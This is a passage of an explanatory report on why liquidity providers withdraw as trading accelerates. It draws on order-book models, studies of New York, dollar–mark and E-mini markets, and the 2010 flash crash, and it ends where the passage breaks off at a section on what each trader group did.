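# Do liquidity providers withdraw when automated trading accelerates? Evidence from past markets and its meaning for AI trading agents

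## How an order book supplies liquidity and why suppliers pull back

Market liquidity is how easily people can buy or sell an asset quickly, in the amount they want, without moving its price much. It depends on liquidity providers, whose waiting orders or deposited capital let others trade immediately. A market maker is a liquidity provider that does this as a business. Providers are mostly free to withdraw, and when they do, a sale that would normally have little effect can lower the price sharply.

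Since at least the 1980s, economists have studied why liquidity providers pull back, first among human market makers and later among trading programs. The same question now arises for AI trading agents, which are systems built on a language model or a learning algorithm that decide on trades without a person approving each one. An answer has to start with how providers supply liquidity, because a provider who pulls back may be helping to break the market or may be pricing risk correctly, and it can be hard to tell which from a price chart.

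### The order book

An order book is the list of all waiting offers to buy and sell an asset on an exchange, sorted by price. More than half of the world's financial markets used one when Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Limit order books*, surveyed the subject. A limit order waits in the book at a stated price. A market order trades at once against waiting orders. Suppose the book for some share looks like this:

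| Price | Shares waiting to buy | Shares waiting to sell |
|---|---|---|
| 100.30 | | 800 |
| 100.20 | | 500 |
| 100.10 | | 300 |
| 99.90 | 300 | |
| 99.80 | 500 | |
| 99.70 | 800 | |

The lowest ask is 100.10 and the highest bid is 99.90. The gap between them, 0.20, is the spread. Depth is the quantity waiting at or near the best prices. Here it is 300 shares on each side at the best price, or 1,600 on each side counting every price in the table. Price impact is how far a trade of a given size moves the price. A market order to buy 600 shares takes all 300 at 100.10 and another 300 at 100.20, for an average of 100.15, and raises the lowest ask to 100.20.

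Now suppose providers have reduced their offers to 100 shares at 100.10, 150 at 100.20, 200 at 100.30 and 300 at 100.40. The same order for 600 shares fills at all four prices, pays about 100.27 on average and leaves the lowest ask at 100.40. The spread before the order was 0.20 in both cases, so anyone watching only the spread would have missed the change.

Real order books can hold little volume at the best price. Daníelsson and Payne (2010), in *Liquidity determination in an order driven market*, reconstructed the book of an electronic system on which banks exchanged dollars for German marks in October 1997. On average, orders worth just over $3 million waited at the best buying price, barely enough for one market order of average size, and $24–25 million waited within ten of the smallest permitted price steps. Many people who want to trade don't place orders until the price suits them,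 so a sparse book need not mean that few want to trade. Bouchaud (2010), in *The endogenous dynamics of markets*, argued that this hidden willingness to trade is large while the visible part is tiny, which would explain why prices react so strongly to small disturbances.

Resilience is how quickly new orders replace those that a large trade removes from the book. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Limit-order book resiliency after effective market orders*, measured it using 2003 order records from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange. Spread and depth returned to their averages within about 20 updates of the best quotes. In one earlier study they review, however, the book failed to refill reliably after more than 60% of large trades. The time that 20 updates take also varies by market. In European share-index futures in 2016–17, a new event arrived at the best quotes every 0.03 seconds on average,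 so 20 would take well under a second, while in a rarely traded stock they might take many minutes. A faster market can therefore refill sooner in clock time even if its liquidity providers are no more willing to return.

The idea of resilience goes back to *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985), which defines it as the speed at which prices recover from an *uninformative* shock. If a trade carried real news, there is no reason to expect the price to recover.

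### The provider's two risks

A provider who buys at 99.90 and sells at 100.10 earns 0.20 on the two trades. Providers make their money from this difference, and the strategy can go wrong in two ways.

One risk to the provider is adverse selection, the loss from trading with people who know more or react sooner. Gould and colleagues cite the economists Copeland and Galai, who in 1983 described a limit order as an option that its owner offers to the entire market. A sell order at 100.10 gives everyone the right to buy at 100.10 for as long as the order stays in the book. If news lifts the share's value to 101, the first trader to act on it gains 0.90 at the provider's expense. Reading a public announcement a moment before others is enough to make this gain, even without private information, so traders race to trade at outdated prices.

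The other risk is unwanted inventory. Buyers and sellers rarely arrive together, so a provider who has just bought from several sellers holds shares that may lose value before a buyer arrives. *Price Pressures* (Hendershott and Menkveld, 2010) describes the usual remedy, in which the market maker lowers both quotes, say from 99.90 and 100.10 to 99.80 and 100.00. The lower ask attracts buyers, the lower bid discourages further sellers, and the position shrinks. The price temporarily sits below what the share is worth, even though there has been no bad news about the company.

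A provider can protect itself by hedging with a related asset, which costs money, or by unloading its inventory with a market order, which means paying another trader's spread. It can also keep quoting at worse prices, or cancel its quotes. Cancelling takes one message, is free on most exchanges, and prevents new trades, although the provider keeps the shares it already holds. The main drawback is losing its place in the queue, since most exchanges fill the oldest order first among those at the same price. That place is valuable in calm conditions, but when the price is about to jump, the front of the queue is the worst position because those orders are the first to be filled at the old price.

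Providers cancel constantly, mostly for routine reasons. In the dollar–mark records, around 60% of limit orders never traded. A burst of cancellations by itself is therefore weak evidence of trouble.

### How the mix of traders sets the spread

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that adverse selection alone produces a spread, even when the market maker has no costs, is indifferent to risk and makes no profit. In a simple example, a share is worth either 99 or 101, with equal chance. A fraction *m* of the traders who might arrive next know the value, and they buy if it is 101 and sell if it is 99. The rest don't know the value and buy or sell with equal chance, for reasons such as needing cash. The market maker cannot tell the two groups apart, and competition pushes it to set prices at which it just breaks even.

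Call the ask price *A*. With probability *m*/2 the next arrival is an informed buyer, who costs the market maker 101 − *A*. With probability (1 − *m*)/2 it is an uninformed buyer, on whom the market maker earns *A* − 100 on average. Breaking even requires

*m*(101 − *A*) = (1 − *m*)(*A* − 100), which gives *A* = 100 + *m*.

By the same reasoning the bid is 100 − *m*, and the spread is 2*m*. What happens when trading picks up depends on who does the extra trading:

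| Traders in the market | Informed share *m* | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10 informed, 90 uninformed | 10% | 0.20 |
| 30 informed, 90 uninformed | 25% | 0.50 |
| 10 informed, 270 uninformed | about 3.6% | about 0.07 |
| 30 informed, 270 uninformed | 10% | 0.20 |

Tripling the number of informed traders more than doubles the spread, while tripling the number of uninformed traders cuts it by almost two thirds. Tripling both groups leaves the spread unchanged. A different model gives a similar result. In a presentation revisiting the 1985 work, Kyle (2023) notes that more uninformed trading makes a market more liquid, while more private information makes it less liquid and more volatile.

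A market maker cannot see the figures in the table, but it can see volume. Glosten and Milgrom point out that if informed trading tends to come with high volume, an unexpected rise in volume should lead the market maker to suspect that more of the next traders are informed, and to widen the spread. Evidence from real markets fits this. Lee, Mucklow and Ready (1993), in *Spreads, Depths, and the Impact of Earnings Information*, found wider spreads and less depth after high volume in New York shares, and Daníelsson and Payne found the same pattern in the dollar–mark market.

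The market maker also learns from each trade. With *m* at 10%, a single purchase raises its estimate of the share's value from 100 to 100.10, and its next quotes are 100.00 and about 100.20. That rise has no tendency to reverse. The market maker learns faster when more traders are informed. In Glosten and Milgrom's own example, doubling the informed share from 10% to 20% roughly doubles the spread at any given state of knowledge, but prices then need only about a quarter as many trades to reflect nearly everything the informed traders know. A market can therefore become expensive to trade in for a short while and then cheap again, even when nothing has gone wrong.

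The market can also shut down if uninformed traders give up as the spread widens, instead of paying any price as unrealistically assumed above. The market maker then loses the customers who cover its losses to informed traders. In one of Glosten and Milgrom's examples, when 30% of traders are informed, there may be no ask price at which the market maker breaks even, so trading on that side stops. Without those trades, the market maker can't learn what the informed traders know, and the market stays closed until the information comes out some other way.

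In Glosten and Milgrom's model, informed traders only take liquidity, but in an order book they can also supply it by posting limit orders and waiting. *Liquidity and Information in Limit Order Markets* (Roşu, 2020) models traders who choose between the two. In that model, a higher share of informed traders narrows the spread, speeds up the refilling of the book and leaves price impact unchanged. So more informed trading reduces liquidity when informed traders are in a hurry, but may well not when they have time to wait.

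### Three meanings of acceleration

People who say that a market has accelerated may mean an increase in any of three things. *Activity* is the number of trades per minute. *Speed* is how quickly trading systems can receive data, post and cancel orders, and trade. *Automation* is the share of trading that machines do.

The effect of activity depends on the mix of traders, as the table shows. Speed matters because the provider races to cancel a quote before another trader's market order reaches it. A trader who can react a millisecond sooner than the provider is an informed trader for that millisecond. Faster systems therefore lower the effective *m* when providers have them and raise it when traders who hunt outdated quotes do. The effect of a faster exchange depends on which of these groups gains more from it.

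Trading can become more automated without becoming faster, as when an AI agent deliberates for a minute before each trade. The worry about automation is more that many machines will reach the same decision together, which people can also do. On 28 May 1962, the US stock market suffered a crash about as severe as the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. *Endogenous Liquidity Crises* (Fosset, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2019) observes that the market in 1962 had traditional market makers and no high-frequency traders, the firms whose programs post, cancel and trade within fractions of a second.

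### From thinning to a loop

An order book thins when its depth falls, whatever the cause, and the spread usually widens too. A provider withdraws when it cancels its orders and posts none near the current price. A market maker that used to offer 300 shares at 100.10 and now offers 100 at 100.25 has thinned the book but not withdrawn, so a buyer can still buy immediately.

Either can become self-reinforcing. The basic loop runs entirely inside the order book:

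1. Something moves the price sharply, perhaps news, perhaps one clumsy large order.
2. Providers suspect that somebody knows something. They cancel, or refill more slowly, and depth falls.
3. The next market orders, though of ordinary size, meet a thinner book and move the price further.
4. The larger move looks like more evidence of hidden information, and providers pull back again.

Fosset and colleagues looked for this loop in futures on European shares and German government bonds between September 2016 and April 2017. In the share-index contract, the stronger the price trend in either direction over roughly the past 1,000 seconds, the weaker the flow of liquidity into the book over the next 50 seconds. The correlation was about −0.3, so the feedback was moderate. They then simulated an order book in which past price moves led to cancellations, and increased the strength of this feedback.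 The book never emptied when the feedback was below a critical strength, but a crisis was certain to occur eventually when it was above. If real markets work this way, their feedback must usually be below the critical strength, and crises occur either because it is very close to that level or because it varies and occasionally exceeds it.

Borrowed money makes the loop more dangerous. In *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, Brunnermeier and Pedersen note that liquidity providers trade partly on credit. A lender finances most of a position and requires the trader to cover the rest, the margin, with its own capital. A firm with $100 of capital and a 10% margin can hold $1,000 of shares. If the price falls by 2%, the shares are worth $980 and the firm's capital is down to $80, which supports only $800 of shares, so it has to sell $180 worth. Those sales push the price down further and cause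 new losses, a process Brunnermeier and Pedersen call the loss spiral. In the margin spiral, the lender responds to the more volatile market by raising the margin, which it may or may not do. If the margin rises to 12.5%, the $80 supports only $640 of shares, and the firm has to sell $340 worth. A firm that is selling to meet its lender's demands can't buy from others, so liquidity shrinks when demand for it is highest.

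The two spirals are worse together because each adds to the fraction of a price fall that feeds into the next one. If that fraction is *f*, the total fall is 1 + *f* + *f*² + … = 1/(1 − *f*) times the initial one. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's formula for the effect of a loss of capital on the price has this form. If one spiral acts alone and *f* is 0.3, the total fall is 1.43 times the initial one. If both spirals contribute 0.3, *f* is 0.6 and the total fall is 2.5 times the initial one. Their model also has a threshold for providers' capital below which the market cannot stay liquid, so a tiny loss that crosses it makes liquidity drop in a single jump.

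Events in October 1987 look much like this. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite the US regulator's finding that, by the end of trading on 19 October, thirteen of the New York Stock Exchange's specialist units (the designated market makers for its shares) had no buying power left. In the same month the margin on a share-index futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000. *Time Variation in Liquidity*, by Comerton-Forde, Hendershott and colleagues, provides systematic evidence from calmer years, following the specialists' positions and revenues daily from 1994 to 2004. Spreads widened after specialists lost money or built up large positions, especially when the losses or positions were very large. After small specialist firms merged with richer ones, liquidity in the shares they handled became somewhat less sensitive to such losses. This is what one would expect if providers pull back because they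 are short of capital, and not only because they fear informed traders.

But most disturbances die out, so something must usually break the loop. Lenders sometimes do this by lowering margin requirements when they know that a price has fallen only for lack of buyers and can expect it to rebound. More often, other traders do it, because a wide spread gives them a reason to post limit orders. Daníelsson and Payne found that new limit orders arrive when the book is thin, although they also found volatility and illiquidity reinforcing each other.

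Two recent simulations suggest that market stability depends heavily on traders who have a firm idea of what the asset is worth. In *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II* (2026), forced selling by indebted traders added practically nothing to the stress as long as orders kept pulling the price back towards a fundamental value, because sellers could always get out near that value. *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) removed this pull and gave traders high leverage, and the market collapsed without an outside shock. Indebted traders breached their limits thousands of times in each third of the run. With the pull restored, a deliberate wave of selling caused 89 breaches while it lasted and none afterwards. However, the modeller sets the strength of the pull, and nobody can measure it in a real market in advance.

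### Four questions for every case

Four questions help to separate a sensible response to risk from a failure that feeds on itself.

A price change that lasts suggests that trades carried information and that providers were right to step aside, while one that reverses suggests that the price moved for lack of anyone to trade with. But some reversal is normal, because it is how providers are paid for carrying inventory. In Hendershott and Menkveld's records of New York specialists from 1994 to 2005, an unexpected $100,000 of inventory pushed a share's price 0.28% away from its underlying value on average, and half of that gap closed within 0.92 days. In the smallest companies, the specialists' positions took over two days to shrink by half. Hendershott and Seasholes (2006), in *Market Maker Inventories and Stock Prices*, found that the shares specialists held most of outperformed those they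 held least of by 0.33% over the next five days. Without such gains, few firms would buy during a rush to sell. A reversal therefore points to a failure of liquidity only if it is far larger than this normal compensation.

Thinning in an order book is part of a feedback loop if it causes more selling or more thinning. The usual measures, such as volatility and turnover, don't show whether this happened. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) compares two theoretical markets of equal size, one where traders follow the last price move and one where they trade against it. Both have the same volatility and turnover. Yet when the traders' effect on the price is as large as that of a typical piece of news, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average in the first market and 1.2 in the second. Telling such markets apart requires looking at the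 order of events: whether price falls follow earlier falls, whether cancellations follow price jumps, and whether the later sellers had a choice.

A withdrawal can be judged by whether liquidity returns without intervention and how soon. For an ordinary trade, twenty updates of the best quotes is a reasonable benchmark. If the book refills only after an authority halts trading or someone injects capital, the failure is more serious. Slow recovery can also have a structural cause. In Aldridge's model, market makers leave all at once when the amount of money in trend-following strategies passes a threshold, and they return only after it has fallen well below that threshold, so removing the original trigger would not be enough to bring them back.

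In the worked example with ten informed and ninety uninformed traders, the uninformed traders bear the cost. Each loses 0.10 on average and each informed trader gains 0.90, so nine units of money pass from the uninformed to the informed, and the market maker breaks even. In a spiral, the losers are indebted holders who sell at the bottom, and sometimes market makers. Rivals or creditors took over several market makers after the 1987 crash. The hardest losses to measure are those of people who wanted to trade but found no acceptable price, because trade records don't include trades that never happened.

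## Busy periods in ordinary trading: New York shares and the dollar–mark market

The idea that liquidity providers pull back when trading picks up comes from studies of ordinary days, when acceleration meant only more activity. Lee and colleagues found that New York shares became less liquid after high volume and also before earnings announcements, in which companies publish their profits. Liquidity fell more before announcements that then moved the price a lot, so providers seem to have had some idea which ones would matter. Since announcement dates are usually known in advance, a provider can suspect, even without seeing unusual trading, that some people already have the figures.

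British shares behaved differently. *Daily closing inside spreads and trading volumes around earnings announcements*, which covers UK firms from 1986 to 1994, reports that spreads began to narrow 15 days before an announcement and narrowed further by the end of the announcement day. London then relied on competing dealers and had no public order book, which may explain some of the difference.

### One week of dollars and marks

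The dollar–mark records allow a closer look because they contain every order, timed to a hundredth of a second. Daníelsson and Payne studied about 130,000 orders from 6 to 10 October 1997, with roughly five limit orders for every market order. They divided the week into 20-second intervals, each with an average of three or four trades worth about $6 million in total. For each interval they recorded volume, volatility (the size of the price change), the spread and the depth.

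After a volatile interval, traders sent more market and limit orders, but limit orders increased more, so their share of all orders rose. Many of the new limit orders were at poor prices, so the spread widened and the book thinned. The higher share of limit orders therefore did not mean that providers were supplying more liquidity. Depth was lower in the volatile interval and in each of the next six, more than two minutes in total.

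Volume by itself had a milder effect. With volatility held constant, heavy trading coincided with less depth in the same 20 seconds but more depth over the next two minutes. Daníelsson and Payne explain this by separating the two sides of the book. After a burst of buying, the orders waiting to sell decreased, but the orders waiting to buy increased by more. The whole book was moving up, as one would expect if providers treat purchases as a sign that the dollar is worth more than they thought. Unwanted inventory is a weaker explanation because it gives no obvious reason for both sides to shift after trades on one side.

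Trades also affected how quickly others refilled the book. This is how often the next event was a fresh sell order at the best price or better:

| What had just happened | Chance of a fresh sell order at the best price |
|---|---|
| Average over all events | 15.6% |
| Somebody cancelled a sell order at the best price | 18.8% |
| Somebody bought with a market order | 10.2% |
| Somebody bought with a market order five events earlier | 12.5% |

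So traders tended to replace cancelled orders, but they hesitated to replace orders that a purchase had used up. Daníelsson and Payne call this dynamic illiquidity.

Their coefficients also allow a rough estimate of how strongly volatility and thin books reinforced each other in what they call "a vicious liquidity/volatility cycle". About 11% of a lasting rise in volatility fed back into further volatility through wider spreads. Using the formula 1/(1 − *f*), the total effect was about 1.13 times the initial one, ignoring any feedback through volume. The loop existed but was far too weak to sustain itself that week. One week is a small sample, and volume, volatility and spreads together explained only 7–12% of the variation in depth.

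A much longer record casts some doubt on the half of the cycle in which volatility reduces depth. Nguyen, Engle and colleagues (2012), in *Liquidity and Volatility in the U.S. Treasury Market*, used five-minute data on US government debt from 2006 to 2015. Depth and volume helped explain later volatility much more than volatility helped explain later depth. However, extreme illiquidity and extreme volatility coincided far more often than their usual correlation would suggest, so a ten-year average may be a poor guide to the worst hours.

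### Why the busiest hours can be the deepest

In the same dollar–mark data, trading peaked at around 8:00 and 13:00 GMT, when spreads were narrowest and the book was deepest. This seems contradictory, because if activity drives providers away, the book should have been thinnest at those hours.

Before estimating the effects described above, Daníelsson and Payne divided each observation by the average for that time of day. Their estimates therefore show what happened when the market was busier or more volatile than usual for the hour. The daily pattern, by contrast, shows what happened when everybody expected the market to be busy.

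Expected activity can draw liquidity providers in because people who can choose when to trade prefer to trade when others do. Their presence makes informed traders a smaller share of the market, which narrows the spread. A provider who sees heavy trading at 13:00 can assume that it is the usual crowd, but the same volume at a normally quiet hour may mean that somebody has news.

But being predictable isn't enough to make busy trading safe. Frino, Kovačević and Mollica, in *Depth and spreads in futures markets*, studied the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, from December 2015 to December 2016. These are averages for different parts of the New York trading day:

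| Half-hour | Contracts traded every 10 seconds | Contracts waiting at the best prices |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,139 | 588 |
| One around midday | 343 | 607 |
| Last | 933 | 823 |

Trading is reliably busy at both the open and the close, but the market is deep only at the close. This is probably because opening trades reflect overnight news, while many funds trade at the close because they need the closing price. Nguyen and colleagues confirm that Treasury depth also tends to disappear just before scheduled economic news. Liquidity providers seem to care most about what the extra traders are likely to know, and whether the extra activity is unexpected is only one clue to that.

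### The time between trades

Activity can also be measured trade by trade. Dufour and Engle (1999), in *Time and the Price Impact of a Trade*, took 18 of the most traded New York shares over 62 trading days from November 1990 to January 1991, and asked whether a trade moves the price more when it follows closely on the previous one. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, they estimated the immediate impact of a purchase as

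impact (in %) = 0.0259 − 0.0023 × ln(*T*),

where *T* is the number of seconds since the last trade, plus one. A purchase in the same second as the previous trade raised the price by about 0.026% on average, and one that came a minute later by about 0.016%.

Trades in quick succession had a significantly larger impact on prices in 13 of the 18 shares. Time of day explained little of this, apart from some differences in the first half-hour, so the effect again came mostly from unexpected bursts of trading. Trades in quick succession were also more likely to be followed by others in the same direction.

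Dufour and Engle compared the busiest and quietest moments in their sample. At 10:00 on 17 January 1991, an unexpected purchase of Fannie Mae shares raised the price by 0.069% within about six minutes, more than three times the effect of a purchase around midday on Christmas Eve. The price took about 4 minutes to settle in the busy market and more than 23 in the quiet one. But 17 January was the first trading day after US-led forces began bombing Iraq, so news was arriving as well as more trades.

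The result weakened when Dufour and Engle added trade size and the spread. The time between trades remained significant in only eight shares, and quick trades still had the larger impact in only six of those. They also found that short gaps tended to follow large price changes, so some of the activity was a response to price moves rather than their cause. Grammig, Theissen and Wuensche (2007), in a paper also called *Time and the Price Impact of a Trade*, challenge the original interpretation with evidence from a different model. *Time-Varying Arrival Rates of Informed and Uninformed Trades* estimates how many informed and uninformed traders are present, and finds that the market is deeper when there are more trades. Busy markets are often liquid, and the evidence for thinning is strongest when the activity is unexpected and the price is already moving.

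### Does the finding hold in faster markets?

People typed most of these orders in the 1990s, but in 2016 high-frequency traders in the E-mini were competing from computers housed next to the exchange's. Frino and colleagues divided 220 trading days into about 508,000 ten-second intervals. An extra 1,000 contracts traded in an interval was associated with about 16% less depth at the end of that interval and a slightly wider spread.

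This agrees with the older finding but supports it less strongly than it seems to. A market order removes waiting orders by definition, so some of the fall in depth would occur even if no provider withdrew. The spread was nearly always at the smallest step the exchange allowed, so it had little room to vary. Stronger evidence is that when trading was heavy, the price moved further against providers in the second after a trade. This loss grew by about 0.25 basis points (hundredths of a percent) for each extra 1,000 contracts, compared with a spread of 1.2 basis points.

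Share data from the electronic era confirm the pattern but suggest a different cause. *Liquidity, Volume, and Volatility* (Bogousslavsky and Collin-Dufresne, 2019) uses a broad sample of US shares from after 2001, when exchanges had begun quoting prices in cents. In large companies, spreads and volume rose together even at the same level of volatility. Most theory predicts otherwise, since heavy trading that leaves the price steady is probably uninformed. Small companies fit the standard models of adverse selection. The published version, *Liquidity, Volume, and Order Imbalance Volatility* (Collin-Dufresne and Bogousslavsky, 2023), attributes the result for large companies to inventory risk. A provider that meets alternating buyers and sellers holds little inventory, but one that meets 50 buyers and then 50 sellers carries a large position in between, even if the total volume is the same.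 Providers may therefore be cautious mainly because of informed traders in some markets and lopsided order flow in others.

### Orders that wait and orders that refill

All of this evidence could be misleading if waiting orders are a poor measure of liquidity. CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, raises this objection in a paper on the market turmoil of April 2025, when new US tariffs sent share prices down. A provider who shows only ten contracts but replaces them as soon as they trade can serve as many customers as one who leaves a hundred in the book. In the E-mini in 2016, an average of about 630 contracts were waiting at the best prices, while traders submitted orders for nearly 2,000 contracts at those prices every ten seconds. Most of these orders were soon cancelled, but a snapshot of the book still misses much of what is on offer.

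CME reported that E-mini volume on 7 April 2025 was 99% above its first-quarter average. Morning depth at the top three price levels had fallen by 27% one week and a further 68% the next, to less than a quarter of its late-March level. If refilling had not sped up, an order of a given size should have had to trade through roughly four times as many price levels as in late March.

CME measured how the number of different prices traded within a single second varied with the number of contracts traded. Around the market's opening in the week of 17 March, when 235 contracts traded in a second, they traded at an average of 5.2 different prices. In the week of 7 April the average was 10.8, so it about doubled instead of quadrupling. The comparison is rough, because the depth figures start a week later and cover a slightly later quarter of an hour. Still, CME seems to be right that waiting depth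 exaggerated the problem. Liquidity did deteriorate, though, since trading $59 million in one second cost about 5.4 basis points, up from 2.1.

CME calls the higher cost a rational repricing of risk. It compares actual costs with a rule of thumb that estimates impact from the spread, the expected volatility and the square root of the order's size relative to daily volume. The rule fits well in most weeks, but in the week of 7 April actual costs were about a quarter higher than it predicted. The rule also takes volatility as given, so if thin books were making prices more volatile, the extra cost from that feedback would appear justified. CME also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it earns fees when people trade its futures, and the paper compares those futures favourably with funds that track the same index.

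A better test would follow orders of a fixed size placed for reasons unrelated to news, such as a pension fund investing its monthly contributions. It would compare the price when the fund decided to trade with the average price it paid and the price some minutes later. This would separate the order's impact from price moves that would have happened anyway, which a count of prices within one second does not do. It would also include all the liquidity that providers added while the order was being filled.

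One older measure, used in Engle and Lange's *Predicting VNET* (2001), comes fairly close. It defines depth as the difference between the numbers of shares bought and sold while the price moves by a set amount. Because it uses completed trades, it captures refills as well as waiting orders. *Measuring, Forecasting and Explaining Time Varying Liquidity in the Stock Market*, an earlier paper on the same measure, reports that depth in New York shares rose with volume, but less than proportionally, and fell with the number of trades. Suppose that trading doubles and depth rises by half. The market can absorb more than before, but if the gap between buying and selling also doubles, the price moves a third further. On this evidence, the old finding isn't just an artefact of counting waiting orders, although the data come from 1990–91 and refilling is much faster today.

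### Caution or a loop?

By the four questions set out earlier, most of this looks like sensible caution. The price changes tended to last, so providers who had left their old quotes in place would have lost money. In Dufour and Engle's estimates, prices in busy markets moved to a new level and stayed there. Daníelsson and Payne cite earlier work by Payne showing that trades in the same dollar–mark data had permanent effects on the exchange rate.

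There is some evidence of feedback, but the effect is weak in normal conditions, and the Treasury data don't show whether it strengthens in extreme ones. In the dollar–mark market, depth recovered within minutes without intervention. Recovery took longer in April 2025. By the week of 21 April, trades in a busy second near the close took place at 4.5 prices, close to the 3.8 of mid-March. This recovery was partly due to the US government's pause of many of the tariffs on 9 April.

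People who needed to trade immediately bore the cost, which rose from about $12,000 to $32,000 for the $59 million order. CME's figures don't show how much of this went to providers as payment for risk and how much providers lost to better-informed traders. Many people can avoid such costs by waiting. In an earlier version of their study, *Measuring and explaining liquidity on an electronic limit order book*, Daníelsson and Payne (2001) advise traders without special information to wait briefly after a burst of market orders so that others can refill the book.

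## The US stock market crash of 6 May 2010

The loop between volatile prices and thin order books died out within minutes on the ordinary days studied above, but it grew on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash. The E-mini, the futures contract on the S&P 500 index, lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and the buy orders waiting in its book shrank to less than 1% of their level that morning. Most of the fall reversed within half an hour.

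The US securities regulator (the SEC) and the futures regulator (the CFTC) investigated the crash together and published their findings on 30 September as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes them at length.

### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

Investors were already worried about European government debt that day. The cost of insuring against a Greek default was rising, and at about 1:00 p.m. New York time the euro began to fall sharply. By 2:30 the Dow Jones index of US shares was down about 2.5%. Waiting buy orders in the E-mini had also fallen by more than half before the crash began, from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. This is roughly what one would expect from cautious liquidity providers on a day of alarming news.

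At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. The company left the selling to a program, and no other trader had changed its E-mini position by as much in a single day that year. The regulators did not name the company. According to MarketWatch, many people blamed Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the market.

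At first there were enough buyers. They included funds that wanted exposure to shares, and arbitrageurs, who buy futures and sell the equivalent shares when the two prices drift apart. High-frequency traders also built up a combined position of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they normally hold. Then, between 2:41 and 2:44, they sold about 2,000 of these at whatever price they could get, competing with the selling program. The E-mini fell by about 3% in those four minutes. SPY, a large fund that tracks the same index, also fell by about 3% because the arbitrageurs were selling shares against the futures they bought.

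Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's total, yet their combined position grew by only about 200. They were mostly passing the same contracts to one another, so the high volume did not reflect high demand. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. Buy-side depth fell to $58 million, and the price lost another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

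At 2:45:28 the exchange's systems paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. They do this when filling stop orders, which turn into sales once the price drops to a chosen level, would move the E-mini by more than six index points (then a little under 0.6%). During the pause, traders can still post and cancel orders, and an auction then sets a new starting price. After trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise, and by 3:08 they had nearly returned to their level before the drop.

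### The second collapse, in single shares

Share trading got worse while the futures were recovering. The sudden price falls had triggered automatic pauses that many liquidity providers had built into their systems, and staff then had to decide whether to resume trading. They told the regulators that they had worried about faulty price data, their losses, and whether their systems could handle the volume. They also feared that exchanges would cancel some trades. If a firm had bought a falling share and sold something else as a hedge, cancelling the purchase would leave it with only the hedge. Some suspected a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, because prices had dropped in so many markets at once.

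Some providers came back with wider spreads or smaller orders, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others traded by hand but could follow only a few stocks while volume rose nearly tenfold. The firms that usually fill small investors' orders from their own inventory started sending most of them to the exchanges, where those orders competed for the few remaining buy orders.

Market makers in shares had to quote a buying and a selling price at all times. They could meet this duty with stub quotes, which were placeholders at prices where nobody expected to trade, such as a bid of one cent or an ask of $100,000. If providers cancel all three bids in the example book from the start (99.90, 99.80 and 99.70) and the next bid is a stub quote at 0.01, a market order to sell 100 shares brings in $1 instead of $9,990. Trades like this happened, and many came from stop orders that small investors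 had placed to limit their losses.

About 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, were at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 level. The exchanges cancelled those trades that evening. Most prices had returned to sensible levels by about 3:00, once liquidity providers had checked their data and resumed quoting.

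Absurd prices of this kind occurred in the share market, where market makers had a duty to quote, but not in the E-mini, which had no market makers with that duty. A duty that a one-cent bid can satisfy does not help sellers and may harm them, because without the stub quote the order would have found no buyer and the investor would have kept the shares.

### A selling program tied to volume

The mutual fund's program was designed to sell E-mini contracts at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took. In calm conditions, selling more when trading is busy and less when it is quiet usually reduces price impact, because the market can absorb a sale of 900 contracts more easily when 10,000 are trading each minute than when 1,000 are.

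But trading volume is a poor measure of how many people are willing to keep what they buy. If volume rises from 10,000 to 30,000 contracts a minute, the program raises its sales from 900 to 2,700, even if the additional 20,000 are the same few contracts passing back and forth between firms trying to get rid of them. The program effectively treated volume as liquidity, so it sold faster even as buyers became scarcer.

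Its own sales also added to the volume it was following. Suppose that other business amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *h* times, counting the original sale, before somebody keeps it. If all those trades enter the count for the next minute, the program's sales *S* settle where

*S* = 0.09 × (10,000 + *hS*), which gives *S* = 900/(1 − 0.09*h*).

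| Times each contract changes hands | Program's sales per minute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 989 |
| 5 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 9,000 |
| 12 | keep rising until the order is complete |

The arithmetic is the same as in the loss spiral, with *f* equal to 0.09*h* and a critical *h* of about 11. Real trading is messier, and nobody knows how many times the fund's contracts changed hands. But the example shows that 9% of volume can become a large amount when traders resell quickly. The regulators found that the program sold faster as volume rose, although fundamental buyers and arbitrageurs had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders.

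The program's pace fits this account. At the E-mini's average volume over the previous three days, about 5,900 contracts a minute, the sale would have taken around two hours and twenty minutes, but it took about twenty minutes. By 2:45 the program had sold some 35,000 contracts, or about 2,700 a minute. Within the previous year, the same company had made a sale at least as large, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours, or fewer than 250 a minute.

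Either a minimum price or a fixed limit on contracts sold per minute would have broken the feedback loop between selling and volume. The E-mini's depth was also public, and it fell as volume rose. An AI agent that uses recent volume to judge how much it can sell would repeat the mistake, however sophisticated its reasons for selling.

### What each group of traders did

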